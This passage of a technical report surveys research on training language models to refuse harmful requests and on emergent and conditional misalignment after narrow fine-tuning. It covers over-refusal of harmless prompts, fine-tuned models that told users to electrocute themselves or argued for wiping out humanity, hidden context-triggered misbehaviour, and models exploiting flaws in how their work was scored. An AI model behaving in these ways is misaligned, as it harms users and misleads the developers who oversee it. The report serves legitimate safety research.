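OR-Bench is a fairer test here than XSTest because the contrastive training included XSTest's prompts. Safety fell by one or two points on the larger models and rose on the smallest.

The main drawback was a decline in other abilities. Llama's accuracy on one set of science questions fell from 56% to 51%, and a judge preferred its replies to those of the basic model only 46% of the time. Methods that edit the model's activations directly caused similar or larger losses. One of them matched the contrastive stage on OR-Bench for Qwen2.5-7B, but the judge preferred its replies only 36% of the time.

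### Choosing the share of refusals

Manacá is a Brazilian Portuguese model with 1.7 billion parameters. Menezes and colleagues trained it to refuse with a mixture of refusals, helpful answers to harmless requests, and general data. When they expanded the set of harmful prompts from 50 to 465, from which they generated 1,539 refusals, they left the general data at 200 examples. General data therefore fell from about 49% of the mixture to

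200 / (1,539 + 145 + 200) = 10.6%,

where 145 is the number of helpful answers. Over-refusal nearly doubled, to 50%.

To give general data a share r of a mixture with n other examples, a developer needs n · r / (1 − r) general examples. With n = 1,684 and r = 0.49, that is about 1,620. Menezes and colleagues used 1,700 in the next version, which fixed most of the over-refusal. The model still refused some questions, such as how to help a friend in crisis, so they added more examples of helpful answers to questions like these.

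| Version | Refusals | Helpful answers | General examples | General share | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| v2 | 1,539 | 145 | 200 | 10.6% | 16 of 16 | 17 of 34 |
| v3 | 1,539 | 145 | 1,700 | 50.2% | 14 of 16 | 8 of 34 |
| v4 | 1,539 | 280 | 1,700 | 48.3% | 15 of 16 | 4 of 34 |

The shares here follow from the counts, although Menezes and colleagues give 48.7% for v3.

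They then trained six new versions on the same 1,539 refusals and 280 helpful answers, varying only the amount of general data. With 10% general data, the model refused 11 of the 34 harmless prompts. It refused 3 at 40%, 2 at 50% and 4 at 60%. It refused all 16 harmful prompts with up to 30% general data, then 15 at 40%, 14 at 50% and 15 at 60%.

Over-refusal therefore falls and then rises, but the rise is two prompts, and each point comes from a single training run. Menezes and colleagues say the rise could be noise, and they call the best range of 40% to 50% exploratory. The fall from 11 refusals to 2 is harder to attribute to chance. In a larger test, v4 refused 97.2% of 218 harmful prompts and 9.2% of 184 harmless ones. Even with 184 prompts, the 95% confidence interval for over-refusal runs from 5.8% to 14.3%.

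These results appear to conflict with Xue and colleagues' finding that general data do little to prevent over-refusal, but every Manacá mixture also contained helpful answers to harmless requests, which may have served as closer counterexamples. The version with 10% general data refused 11 harmless prompts, while v2, with nearly the same share but about half as many helpful answers, refused 17. That comparison is also small, but it suggests that developers shouldn't rely on general data alone.

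The quality of the safety data can matter more than their share. In *DataRx*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied assistants that lose some of their safety after fine-tuning on an unrelated task. They added one safety example for every 100 task examples. With no safety data, attacks on Llama 3 8B succeeded 20% of the time on average after fine-tuning on seven tasks. Adding random examples from Aegis, a public safety data set, cut that rate to 7.5%. Random examples from another set, BeaverTails, raised it to 59%, probably because BeaverTails contains many poor examples.

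Zhang and colleagues improved on random choice by selecting prompts where the model's behaviour differed most from the desired refusal. They scored each pair of a prompt and a reply by whether the model's activations were closer to those for typical refusals or typical harmful answers. They then chose the examples with the largest gap between the score for the data set's refusal and the score for the model's own reply to the same prompt. Choosing examples this way reduced the rate of successful attacks to 4% with Aegis and 14% with BeaverTails.

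When Zhang and colleagues varied the ratio for models trained on maths problems, safer models generally refused more of XSTest's harmless prompts. Larger amounts of random BeaverTails data made the models less safe. A few Aegis examples made them much safer, but adding more sometimes raised the rate of successful attacks again. The researchers suggest that the model may have overfitted to the kinds of risk in the selected examples. A ratio that works for one data set can therefore fail for another.

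### Wording the refusal

A typical refusal starts with a stock statement, such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that", and then explains why. Kim and Kim fine-tuned four base models, which had no earlier assistant training, on 1,024 general examples and 256 safety examples. Every version of the safety data used the same harmful prompts, but the replies contained only the statement, only the explanation, or both.

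Llama 3.1 8B answered 40% of harmless prompts that resembled harmful ones after training on both parts, and 65% after training on explanations alone. Its compliance with harmful prompts stayed at 2% on one test and rose from 2% to 6% on the other. When the explanations were specific to the request ("Counterfeiting money is illegal") rather than general remarks about illegal behaviour, the model answered 75% of the harmless prompts and complied with 4% to 5% of the harmful ones.

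Kim and Kim also increased the number of safety examples. The table shows the share of harmless lookalikes that Llama 3.1 8B answered.

| Safety examples | Statement only | Statement and explanation | Explanation only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 46% | 40% | 65% |
| 512 | 32% | 37% | 71% |
| 1,024 | 25% | 36% | 67% |
| 2,048 | 18% | 34% | 66% |

When trained on statements alone, the model answered fewer than half as many lookalikes with 2,048 examples as with 256. Its compliance with harmful prompts fell by only about two percentage points, because compliance was already very low. Explanations protected some models less than others. Qwen2.5-7B went from answering 71% of lookalikes to 56% as the number of explanations increased from 256 to 2,048. With 512 explanations, Mistral and Gemma complied with 11% to 12% of the prompts in one test of harmful requests, so the loss of safety was not always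 small.

The stock opening seems to cause much of the over-refusal. If every refusal starts with the same words, training on each harmful prompt pushes the model towards the same first token, and this effect carries over to similar prompts. Explanations start differently depending on the request. Kim and Kim's measurements fit this account. Models trained with the statement were nearly certain of their first token on harmful prompts, while those trained only on explanations were much less certain.

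A fixed opening can increase over-refusal even if it isn't a refusal. When Kim and Kim put "Thank you for asking!" before every explanation, Llama answered only 45% of harmless lookalikes. With fifteen different refusal statements, it answered 55%, which was more than with one fixed statement but less than with none.

Another experiment linked the statement to particular words. Each of the 256 harmful prompts contained one of five words, such as "shoot" or "steal", and Kim and Kim trained separate versions of Llama, each with the statement added only to replies to prompts containing one of those words. When the word was "shoot", the share of harmless "shoot" prompts that Llama answered fell from 88% to 72%, while the other versions answered 88% to 90%. The effect was less selective for "money", where the share answered fell from 60% to 42% even when the statement accompanied a different word.

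Without the statement, users may have to infer from a warning that the assistant won't help. Putting the statement at the end is a reasonable compromise. Llama then answered 56% of lookalikes, compared with 40% when the statement came first, and still complied with only 2% to 4% of harmful prompts.

### Deciding when to stop

Refusals of harmful and harmless prompts usually rise together during training, so the last version of a model is not necessarily the best. In *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, the probability of refusing ordinary questions also rose early on, reaching about 10% in the early and middle phases of training for a question about how hurricanes form. A developer should save copies of the model throughout training and test each one on harmful prompts, harmless prompts that resemble them, and ordinary requests. A sensible rule is to choose the copy that refuses the fewest harmless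 prompts while keeping compliance with harmful ones within a set limit.

The difficulty of the remaining prompts can also suggest when to stop training. Gupta and colleagues ordered their prompts from hardest to easiest and reported results halfway through. In the second half, 76% of the prompts had produced at most three harmful replies out of 64, which left little for further training to correct. They chose the halfway point after seeing the distribution of difficulty, so it is a less independent test than a stopping rule fixed in advance.

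Training metrics are a poor substitute for sampled replies. Before using demonstrations, Menezes and colleagues tried preference training on an earlier version of Manacá, teaching it to favour one reply over another. By the end, the model ranked the refusal above the harmful answer in nearly every training pair. But when it wrote its own replies to 16 new harmful prompts, it refused none.

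## Foreseeing broad changes from narrow data

Refusals spread from harmful prompts to harmless ones that resemble them. Some training data also change how a model answers prompts with no obvious similarity to the examples. A model trained to write insecure code may start recommending violence, and one trained on right-leaning economics may move right on crime. Checking the data for accidental cues won't reveal this kind of spread, because no shared word or layout connects the two subjects.

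### The insecure-code experiment

Betley, Warncke and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment in 2025, and their paper *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* appeared in *Nature* in January 2026. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with Python, with replies that contained security flaws the assistant did not mention.

They then asked the model open-ended questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. Another model scored the answers for alignment and coherence, with the same cut-offs for misalignment that Saxena later used. On the eight main questions, the fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, while the original model almost never did. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the fine-tuned model told users to electrocute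 themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money and argued for wiping out humanity.

Betley and colleagues used two controls to find out which part of the data mattered. A model trained on secure code stayed aligned, so training on programming was not enough to cause the effect. In the "educational" control, the code was still insecure, but the user asked for it for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class. That model also gave almost no misaligned answers. Betley and colleagues concluded that the apparent intention behind the code matters, not just the code. Later tests showed that a model trained on such requests can still misbehave when a prompt resembles its training data.

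The effect also occurs with training data other than code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, with correct, subtly wrong and obviously wrong answers. Training GPT-4o on either kind of wrong answer made it broadly misaligned, more so than training it on insecure code, while training it on correct answers did not. Subtle errors caused slightly more misalignment than obvious ones, so removing only the obvious errors would not solve the problem.

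Wang and colleagues also produced broad misalignment with reinforcement learning, by rewarding a reasoning model for wrong answers. Data written by people caused it only when the fine-tuned model had become slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned. The strongest results therefore come from machine-written datasets in which every reply is bad in the same way, and few developers would assemble such a dataset by accident.

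### How much the effect varies

Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight open models on 13 data sets and tested them for eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and flattery. They left out test questions on the same subject as the training data, since bad medical advice from a model trained on bad medical advice is not a broad change. For each behaviour they calculated

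Δ = (r_after − r_before) / (1 − r_before),

where r is the share of coherent replies that show the behaviour. A model that goes from deceptive replies 60% of the time to 77% has a Δ of 0.17 / 0.40, or about 0.43. The formula makes behaviours with different starting rates comparable, but it can make a modest rise in a common behaviour look large.

The average shift across all the data sets ranged from 0.565 in Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 in Qwen3.8-27B, with no clear relation to model size. Ministral lost 6.7 percentage points on tests of general ability, so part of its shift may reflect lost competence. Qwen's near-zero shift may be due to the training method, LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters. In Qwen, LoRA changed the attention components in only 16 of 64 layers.

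Training these models on insecure code gave an average misalignment rate of 0.00 on Betley and colleagues' eight questions, yet it raised discrimination by 0.18 on the Δ scale. Training on wrong maths answers also gave a rate of 0.00 but raised deception by 0.31. The eight questions are a good guide to how much a model has changed overall, but a poor guide to which behaviours changed. In 68% of cases where two fine-tuned models had the same rate on the questions, they differed by more than 0.20 on at least one of the eight behaviours. Domingues and colleagues trained each combination of model and data only once, so they can't tell how much a second run would differ.

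Unrelated features of the data can also distort the results. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a difference in reply length was the main reason a few good examples seemed to undo misalignment almost at once. When the researchers evened out the lengths, they could repeatedly misalign and realign the same models. Comparisons of good and bad training sets should therefore match reply length as well as prompts.

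### Ideology from defensible answers

Broad changes can also come from data that contain nothing false or harmful. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (*Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, ICML workshop, 2026) trained GPT-4.1 on 200 economics questions with answers. One version of the data had right-leaning answers, which favoured free markets and expressed distrust of intervention, another had left-leaning answers, and a third had balanced ones. All the answers were in dry academic prose, and keyword searches and manual review confirmed that they kept to economics.

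A language model then rated the political lean of replies on other subjects. Graham and colleagues measured each shift by subtracting the original model's average rating from the fine-tuned model's. The model with right-leaning training moved right on most subjects, including criminal justice, the environment and cultural taste, and the model with left-leaning training moved left. Ratings shifted even on everyday matters such as holiday plans and food, but barely changed on deliberately neutral questions, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing. When forced to choose a physical direction, the model with right-leaning training chose to turn right and stir clockwise more often.

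They also built data sets that a business might use. One had 62 practical questions about finance. Another had 50 questions about hiring, performance reviews and conflicts at work, with polished answers that explained individual problems in structural terms and focused on the affected employee's perspective.

| Training answers | Examples | Average shift on other subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Right-leaning economics | 200 | −0.19 |
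| Left-leaning economics | 200 | +0.17 |
| Right-leaning business and finance | 62 | −0.14 |
| Left-leaning business and finance | 62 | +0.13 |
| Workplace HR policy | 50 | +0.15 |

The HR answers moved the model about 90% as far as the left-leaning economics answers did, though politics was incidental to the task. Balanced economics answers moved the model to the right. A data set that looks neutral to its author can still shift a model that started with a different political leaning.

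These shifts are on the judge's own scale, so their practical size is hard to gauge. On OpinionsQA, a public set of survey questions that needs no judge, the score changed only slightly, from +0.05 to +0.01 after right-leaning training and to +0.07 after left-leaning training. Some replies were alarming despite the small average change. When asked eight open questions of the form "What do you think about [group]?", the right-leaning economics model gave extreme answers 28% of the time, while the original model never did. The shifts were also smaller in Gemma-3 12B, an open model, at −0.04 and +0.09.

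Besides shifting the direction of the model's views, training on right-leaning economics made it more willing to go along with prompts that invite extreme views, whether left or right. Its extremity score rose from 0.09 to 0.28 on hard-right prompts and from 0.11 to 0.31 on hard-left ones.

In the food-safety experiment, Graham and colleagues separated content from tone by writing three sets of answers to 100 questions: accurate ones, false ones, and accurate ones in the voice of a wellness magazine. They then tested how firmly the models pushed back when users described dangerous delusions. The original model scored 0.74. Training on the false answers reduced this to 0.10, and training on the accurate answers in a wellness tone reduced it to 0.58. When a user blamed a 5G mast for intrusive thoughts, the original model corrected the mistake but the wellness model sympathised, even though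 fact-checking its training data would have found no errors.

A separate measure of credulity is less convincing, because the wellness model's score rose by 0.27 even on the neutral questions. The judge's scores may partly reflect tone rather than credulity.

Graham and colleagues also asked whether a developer could foresee these changes without training anything. They put five randomly chosen training examples in the original model's system prompt and gave it the same tests. This reproduced most of the shift on economics. On other subjects, the prompted model tended to shift in the same direction but less, and it didn't give the extreme answers.

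This preview takes little compute, but it can miss effects of fine-tuning. On some subjects, the prompt had no effect but fine-tuning had a large one. Examples of Betley and colleagues' insecure code in the prompt did not produce broad misalignment either. Graham and colleagues count that as a correct result, since a prompt can't override safety training. But it would have falsely reassured a developer deciding whether to train on the code.

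### Spreading good behaviour on purpose

If bad behaviour can spread from narrow data, good behaviour might too. OpenAI researchers Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues tested this in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026). They chose 15 traits, including truthfulness, fairness, caution about irreversible harm and openness to correction, and 12 subject areas, such as health, law and engineering. They gave a language model a description of one trait and one area and had it write a realistic conversation in which behaving well was difficult, for instance because people's interests conflicted or the facts were uncertain. Each conversation had its own criteria for grading a reply.

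These conversations made up 5% of the data for a reinforcement learning run, and OpenAI's standard data made up the rest. A comparison model had the same starting point and amount of compute, but trained only on standard data. The model trained with the conversations did better on 44 of 53 evaluations built independently of the new data, with an average gain of 9.1 percentage points over all 53. After correction for the number of tests, 30 gains and three losses were statistically significant.

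Jagadeesh and colleagues ran further versions to find out what caused the gains:

- With health conversations only, the model improved on 17 of 19 evaluations. On impossible coding tasks, where a model can "succeed" only by cheating, its score for not cheating rose from 0.136 to 0.400.
- With health and science left out, the model still improved on tests of medical and mental-health advice.
- With the same conversations but a reward for general helpfulness, it showed no significant gain on any of the ten evaluations they checked. The full version improved significantly on seven of them.

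The last comparison resembles the secure-code control. The prompts were identical, so the difference came from which replies the training favoured.

A drawback of the training was that the model refused more often. Its refusal rate rose from 1.5% to 2.7% in everyday conversations and from 13.2% to 23.9% on the alignment evaluations. More refusals could explain some of the better scores, but when Jagadeesh and colleagues compared only replies where neither model refused, the trained model still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations. It also did better on 14 of the 16 evaluations that drew on real users' data, though by a smaller average margin of 3.6 points.

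They also tried to undo the training by fine-tuning the model on bad medical advice. Its score on a general misalignment test fell by 0.08, compared with 0.36 for a model that had not been through any reinforcement learning. The smaller drop may therefore come from reinforcement learning in general and not from the beneficial traits.

### Replies as evidence about a character

Broad generalisation has three competing explanations, which overlap. The one closest to Betley and colleagues' conclusion is that training replies are evidence about who is speaking. This idea underlies *the persona selection model*, and a small calculation shows how it explains the educational control.

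Suppose the model weighs an ordinary assistant against a malicious one, with starting odds of 1,000 to 1 in favour of the ordinary one. A malicious assistant hides a flaw in its code half the time, and an ordinary one leaves such a flaw by mistake 5% of the time. Each flawed reply then multiplies the odds of malice by 0.5 / 0.05 = 10, so three such replies make the two equally likely. If the user asked for insecure code, both assistants would supply it, say 90% of the time. The multiplier is then 0.9 / 0.9 = 1, and no number of examples changes the odds. The numbers are invented, but the contrast between the two cases doesn't depend on them. Anthropic compares this contrast to the difference between a child who learns to bully and one who learns to play a bully in a school play.

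On this account, the side effects should suit the character the data suggest, whether good or bad. Some of the political results fit this well. A model trained to discuss music like a snobbish classical-music professor moved right on transgender issues and left on the environment. A particular kind of professor might hold both views, though a simple left–right scale doesn't predict the combination.

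The account explains the size of the effects poorly. If it were literally true, training on 6,000 flawed replies should make the model certain that it is malicious, yet GPT-4o answered most questions normally. The account also gives no obvious reason why five examples in a prompt have so much less effect than the same examples in training.

### A broad change may be easier to learn

Alternatively, training may produce the broad change first because it is simpler. A model can learn to give bad advice about everything just by changing its behaviour, but to limit the bad advice to medicine, it must also learn to detect medical questions. Soligo and colleagues defend this view in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (2026).

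If they are right, a model should rarely learn only the narrow behaviour unless something in the training pushes it to. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, looked for exceptions by varying how the step size changed during training. They found no run that fitted the narrow data equally well and stayed much better aligned elsewhere. In general, the better a model fitted the bad examples, the more harmful it became on unrelated questions. Zhang and colleagues accept that they may have missed solutions in which the model learns only the narrow behaviour.

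Saxena's medical models are a counterexample because they misbehaved on unrelated questions almost only when the prompt contained the tag instruction, even though training didn't penalise misbehaviour elsewhere. A narrow rule may be easy to learn when the data contain an obvious marker for it, but hard when the rule is limited only by subject. Simplicity also doesn't explain the educational control, because "always write insecure code" is equally simple whether or not the user asked for such code.

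### Shared internal features

The third explanation is that the same features inside the network contribute to many kinds of bad behaviour, so strengthening them for one task also affects the others. If this is right, researchers should find such features in models trained on different bad data, and changing them directly should make the models more or less misaligned.

Wang and colleagues looked for them with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's activations into many simpler components, many of which correspond to recognisable ideas. Of 2.1 million components in GPT-4o, they took the 1,000 whose activation had risen most after training on bad advice. They tested each by steering, which means adding a multiple of the component to the activations while the model writes. Ten had strong effects both when added and when subtracted. Adding the strongest, which they call the "toxic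 persona" feature, made the original model misaligned, and subtracting it made misaligned models behave better. This feature was active in every misaligned model they examined.

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found something similar in four open models. Steering single features produced misalignment rates of up to 62% in aligned models and brought misaligned ones nearly back to normal. The researchers also searched a million web documents for text related to these features and found stories about villains and domination. This supports the idea that the models learned the characters in pre-training and that fine-tuning only made them more prominent.

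However, the features may not be universal. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) calculated a "misalignment direction" for each of several fine-tuned models from the average difference in activations. In Olmo, an open model, the directions for bad medical and bad financial advice were very similar (0.77 on a scale from −1 to 1), but those for medical advice and insecure code were unrelated (−0.04). Removing the medical direction from the medical model cut its misalignment from 4.5% to 1.3%, while removing the insecure-code direction raised it to 15.3%.

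This is hard to reconcile with one shared feature that explains everything, but the two methods measure different things. An average difference includes everything that training changed, such as a tendency to write code, and could obscure a smaller component that the models share. Measuring feature strength also doesn't explain why training strengthens these features. A "toxic persona" feature may become stronger because the replies are evidence of a toxic character, because strengthening it is the easiest way to fit the data, or both.

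### How far the effect reaches

Li and colleagues offer a more practical way to predict where misalignment will appear. They ran the original model on the training prompts, averaged the activations to get a centre μ, and measured how far each test prompt was from it:

d(x) = 1 − cos(h(x), μ).

Here h(x) is the activation for prompt x, and the cosine is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction. After fine-tuning, prompts closer to the centre produced more harmful replies. Across 12 combinations of model and data, the average rank correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73, where −1 is a perfect inverse ordering. In the original models it was −0.07.

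These figures are for the network layer that gave the strongest correlation. Li and colleagues also averaged harmfulness over groups of up to 20 prompts, so predictions for a single prompt would be less reliable. With the advice data, closer prompts also tended to be more open-ended, which may account for part of the relation. Zhang and colleagues also predicted misalignment from activations recorded before fine-tuning, and their predictions explained 22% to 52% of its variation.

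Distance may explain why format matters. When Li and colleagues rewrote bad medical advice as programming exercises with the same content, it caused much less misalignment on ordinary questions. Rewriting insecure code as advice increased misalignment. Across the data sets they tried, the code versions produced 52.5% less misalignment on average.

They argue that this rules out a complete switch to an evil character, since models told to be evil in a system prompt showed no consistent relation with distance. The average correlation for those models was −0.08, but that average includes −0.66 in Olmo and +0.69 in Gemma, so the comparison isn't very reliable. A milder version of the character account is still possible, in which the model is more likely to adopt the character in situations like those where it learned to do so.

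The effects of small changes to a prompt remain mostly unexplained. Adding a few random tokens to one of the eight questions could change the average harmfulness of the replies by more than 50 points out of 100, and distance did not predict whether it would rise or fall. Domingues and colleagues point out that no one has tested the three explanations against each other on the same models and data.

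### Questions to ask before training

A developer can use the character account to make predictions without settling whether it is the whole truth. The developer first reads a random sample of prompts and replies and asks what kind of author would write them. It helps to ask several people, or a language model that doesn't know the purpose of the data. The developer then asks what else that author would do.

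| Training replies | A likely author | Other behaviour to test |
|---|---|---|
| Code with hidden flaws | Someone who wants to harm the user | Dangerous advice, deception |
| Accurate food advice in a wellness tone | A wellness salesperson | Agreement with false health beliefs |
| HR answers that stress structural causes | A consultant with left-leaning views | Opinions on crime, economics and the environment |
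| Formal answers to legal questions | A cautious lawyer | Hedging, long answers, advice to consult a professional |

The developer of the legal assistant in the last row wanted formality but may also get caution. To check, the developer should count hedges and referrals, as well as formal sentences, in the assistant's answers about cooking, and compare the counts with those for the original model.

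Some other questions are worth asking of any data set:

- Would a decent assistant have given this reply to this request? If it would only have done so for a reason, does the prompt give the reason?
- Do the replies share a tone, an opinion or a level of confidence that the task doesn't require?
- Which of the users' real questions look most like the training prompts in subject and format? Any side effects are likely to be strongest there.
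- What does the original model do with five of the examples in its prompt? A change is a warning, but no change is not an all-clear.

If the likely author has traits the developer doesn't want, the developer can rewrite the replies to fit several authors. For example, some formal legal answers could sound like a blunt lawyer, some like a warm one and some like a cautious one. Formality is then the main thing the replies have in common, so the model is less likely to learn caution from them.

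## Diluting bad examples with ordinary data

A developer who suspects that a training set contains bad examples can't always find and rewrite them all. Two common alternatives are to dilute the suspect data with a larger amount of ordinary data, or to train on the suspect data first and on good examples afterwards. Either can bring a model's score on the usual misalignment tests close to zero, but the model may still misbehave when a prompt resembles the bad examples.

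### Early results in favour of both remedies

In the study that identified the "toxic persona" feature, Wang and colleagues tested dilution on GPT-4o by keeping the training set at 6,000 examples and varying the share of bad ones. Broad misalignment appeared when 25% of the answers to health questions were subtly wrong. In the coding data, it appeared only when 75% of the replies contained insecure code, and it was mild.

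They caution that 25% is not a safe limit, because poisoning attacks have succeeded with much smaller shares. The toxic persona feature was also noticeably more active when only 5% of the data were bad, although the model still scored zero for misalignment.

OpenAI researchers took a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code, and trained it further on secure code. About 120 examples were enough to remove almost all the misalignment. (Their paper gives 35 steps of four examples, which would be 140, while OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) gives 30 steps.) Correct health advice worked nearly as well, leaving 0.5% of answers misaligned after 35 steps. However, the model retrained on health advice still wrote insecure code more often than the one retrained on secure code, so good examples from another subject did less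 to remove the behaviour that had caused the misalignment.

Wang and colleagues claim only that this kind of misalignment is easy to reverse. Some of the other bad behaviours they measured had not returned to their original levels after 180 steps. Differences in reply length may also explain part of such a quick recovery, as they did in *An Emergent Mirage*.

In *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025) compared dilution with methods that change the training itself, such as a penalty for departing from the original model. The penalty prevented misalignment but made it harder to learn harmless tasks that require behaviour very different from the original model's. Mixing in randomly chosen ordinary data didn't interfere with learning, but reduced misalignment only moderately and made some answers incoherent.

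Choosing the ordinary examples carefully gave the best results overall. Kaczér and colleagues scored each candidate by

s = (L_mis − L_al) / (L_al + ε),

where L_al is the average loss per token of an aligned model on the example's answer, L_mis is the average for several deliberately misaligned models, and ε is a small constant that stops very low values of L_al from dominating. A high score means that a misaligned model would be unlikely to give that answer, so training on it should work against the misaligned character. They also removed refusals, which scored highly but led to incoherent answers to general questions.

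These comparisons measured broad misalignment with general questions, so they can't show whether the bad behaviour returns when a question looks more like the training data.

### Poison in the fish recipes

*Conditional misalignment* tests this kind of dilution. In one experiment, the researchers had a language model write recipes for thousands of dishes. Every fish and seafood recipe contained something poisonous, such as crushed oleander leaves on baked cod, and all the other recipes were safe. Poisonous recipes made up 10%, 20% or 30% of the training set.

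They then asked the fine-tuned models the eight questions from the original insecure-code experiment, along with a version of each that mentioned fish or the sea. At a 20% share of poisonous recipes, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary questions. Its rates on three of the sea-related versions were:

| Sea-related question | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| How to make a quick buck in the maritime industry | 4.3% |
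| Which historical figures to invite to a seafood dinner party | 1.4% |
| What to do when bored on a fishing trip | 8.7% |

With 100 answers sampled per question, 1.4% is weak evidence on its own. But the sea-related versions produced more misalignment on average at every share tested, and the rate rose with the share of poisonous recipes. The 20% model did as well as the original GPT-4o on TruthfulQA, a truthfulness test, so a developer using it would have had no warning either.

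The researchers call this conditional misalignment, meaning misaligned behaviour that appears only when the prompt shares features with the training data. A narrow condition can trigger a broad range of misaligned behaviour. None of the three questions asks for a recipe, so the model had learned more than to give harmful fish recipes. Saxena's medical models showed the same pattern, although their training data had not been diluted.

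In GPT-4.1, dilution only partly confined the behaviour to sea-related prompts. The paper's main text reports no misalignment on ordinary questions at any share of bad examples, but its more detailed results show that GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers to several of them when the share was only 10%.

### Insecure code among ordinary conversations

In the recipe experiment, the good and bad examples differed only in the fish. The next experiment mixed the original insecure code with very different data, which consisted of everyday requests from a public collection and GPT-4.1's answers to them. The researchers asked the same eight questions, first without a system prompt and then with one that didn't ask for anything harmful but told the model to fill in a template and format its answer as a Python string.

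| Model | Insecure code in the mixture | Misaligned, no system prompt | Misaligned, code-like format |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20% | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20% | below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | below 2.1% | 43.3% |

Cutting the share of insecure code from 90% to 20% lowered GPT-4o's rate of misalignment under the code-like format by less than three percentage points. Some misalignment remained even at 5%. Putting the question inside a web application's code also brought out the behaviour, so the exact format wasn't essential. Saying the user was a professional Python programmer had a more moderate effect.

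The same thing happened with DeepSeek-V3.1, an open model, and a different kind of bad data. After training on a mixture that included bad security advice, the model seemed aligned until the researchers added "Explain as if I'm a complete beginner" to the questions, as a real user might easily do.

The averages also hide large differences between questions. For some questions, misalignment under the code-like format peaked at a middling share of insecure code and then fell as the share rose. In one of these, the user offers to grant the model a single wish at any cost. For others, misalignment appeared suddenly above some threshold. The researchers trained six models instead of three at the 20%, 50% and 90% shares, and the confidence intervals at the peaks and troughs did not overlap, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

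They don't identify the cause. One possibility is that a model trained mostly on code answers more of these questions with code, which a judge wouldn't normally count as misaligned. Whatever the reason, removing some of the bad examples could make the answers to a particular question worse, even if the average improves.

### Why dilution can teach a boundary

In the mixture of policies, ordinary conversations reduce the weight of "always be misaligned" but not of "be misaligned when the prompt looks like code", because they contain no code-like prompts with good replies. *Conditional misalignment* gives a similar explanation. Training can fit bad examples by changing the model's behaviour in general or only in contexts like those of the examples, and the remedies mainly reverse the general change.

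A boundary that limits a behaviour to certain contexts is useful for something like formality in legal answers. When a model learns a behaviour from bad examples, the developer wants that behaviour gone everywhere, and a boundary only makes the behaviour harder to find.

This may also explain why the two studies of insecure code seem to conflict. Wang and colleagues found misalignment on ordinary questions in models trained on 75% insecure code, whereas the later study found hardly any at 90%. In the first study, the good examples were secure replies to programming requests, so the model couldn't tell from the prompt's format whether the reply would be good or bad. The second study used everyday conversations as good examples, which differed in format from almost all the bad ones. The studies also used different test questions and judges, so the comparison is only suggestive.

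In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), a fixed amount of bad data had a stronger effect when it covered several subjects than when it was concentrated in one, so spreading bad examples over more subjects does not dilute them. The result comes from one model at one scale, but it is consistent with the same account, in which bad examples from many subjects share fewer cues, so a general change is the simplest way to fit them all.

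### Good examples afterwards

*Conditional misalignment* tested the second remedy by training GPT-4o on insecure code alone, then on 100, 1,000 or 10,000 everyday conversations. After 10,000 conversations, the model gave almost no misaligned answers to the ordinary questions. With the code-like format, 0.41% of its answers were misaligned, about ten times the rate on the ordinary questions, and these came from two of the eight questions. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers.

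The remaining 0.41% is only about ten answers out of 2,400, since three models each answered eight questions 100 times. The pattern is more convincing than this single figure because it also appeared in GPT-4.1, in DeepSeek-V3.1, and with good examples from a different collection.

The paper groups this result with the mixing experiments, but the two remedies performed very differently. With 6,000 examples of insecure code followed by 10,000 good examples, bad data made up 37.5% of the total. When the researchers mixed the two kinds of data, GPT-4o's rate under the code-like format was over 22% even when only 20% of the data was bad. The order of training therefore seems to matter a great deal. In a mixture, bad examples keep reinforcing the link between code and misalignment until training ends. If the good examples come last, nothing maintains that link, and further changes to the shared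 parameters can wear it away, as Souly and colleagues found when they continued training models with planted triggers.

Later training doesn't always work this well. In *The Art of (Mis)alignment* (2026), training a misaligned Llama 3.1 model on general preference data about helpfulness and harmlessness lowered its score for unsafe behaviour only from 0.74 to 0.63. After several more rounds of misaligning and realigning, the score settled at about 0.77 and hardly responded to either kind of training. Reusing the data that had caused the harm, with the preferred and rejected replies swapped, worked best, but even that did not return the model to where it started.

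*Conditional misalignment* discusses a more realistic example from Anthropic researchers. During reinforcement learning, their models had learned to exploit flaws in how their work was scored and had become misaligned. Safety training on chat-like prompts then removed the misalignment from chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained in tests where the model acted as an agent, carrying out tasks instead of just answering.

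### Good replies in the bad examples' context

If the problem is that the training data never pair the bad examples' context with a good reply, adding such pairs should help. Mai and Kaczér (2026), in *ContextLift*, do this automatically, without knowing which examples are bad or what subject they cover. Their method has three steps:

1. Take the opening sentences of training prompts, up to the point where the user asks for something.
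2. Copy some ordinary examples and add one of these openings to each copied prompt, usually at the front.
3. Keep the original good answers, and train on the copies along with the rest of the data.

For example, a prompt answered with bad medical advice might begin "I've had a cough for two weeks". The method could add that sentence to a request for a packing list and pair the request with the usual helpful list, so that the sentence no longer predicts a bad reply.

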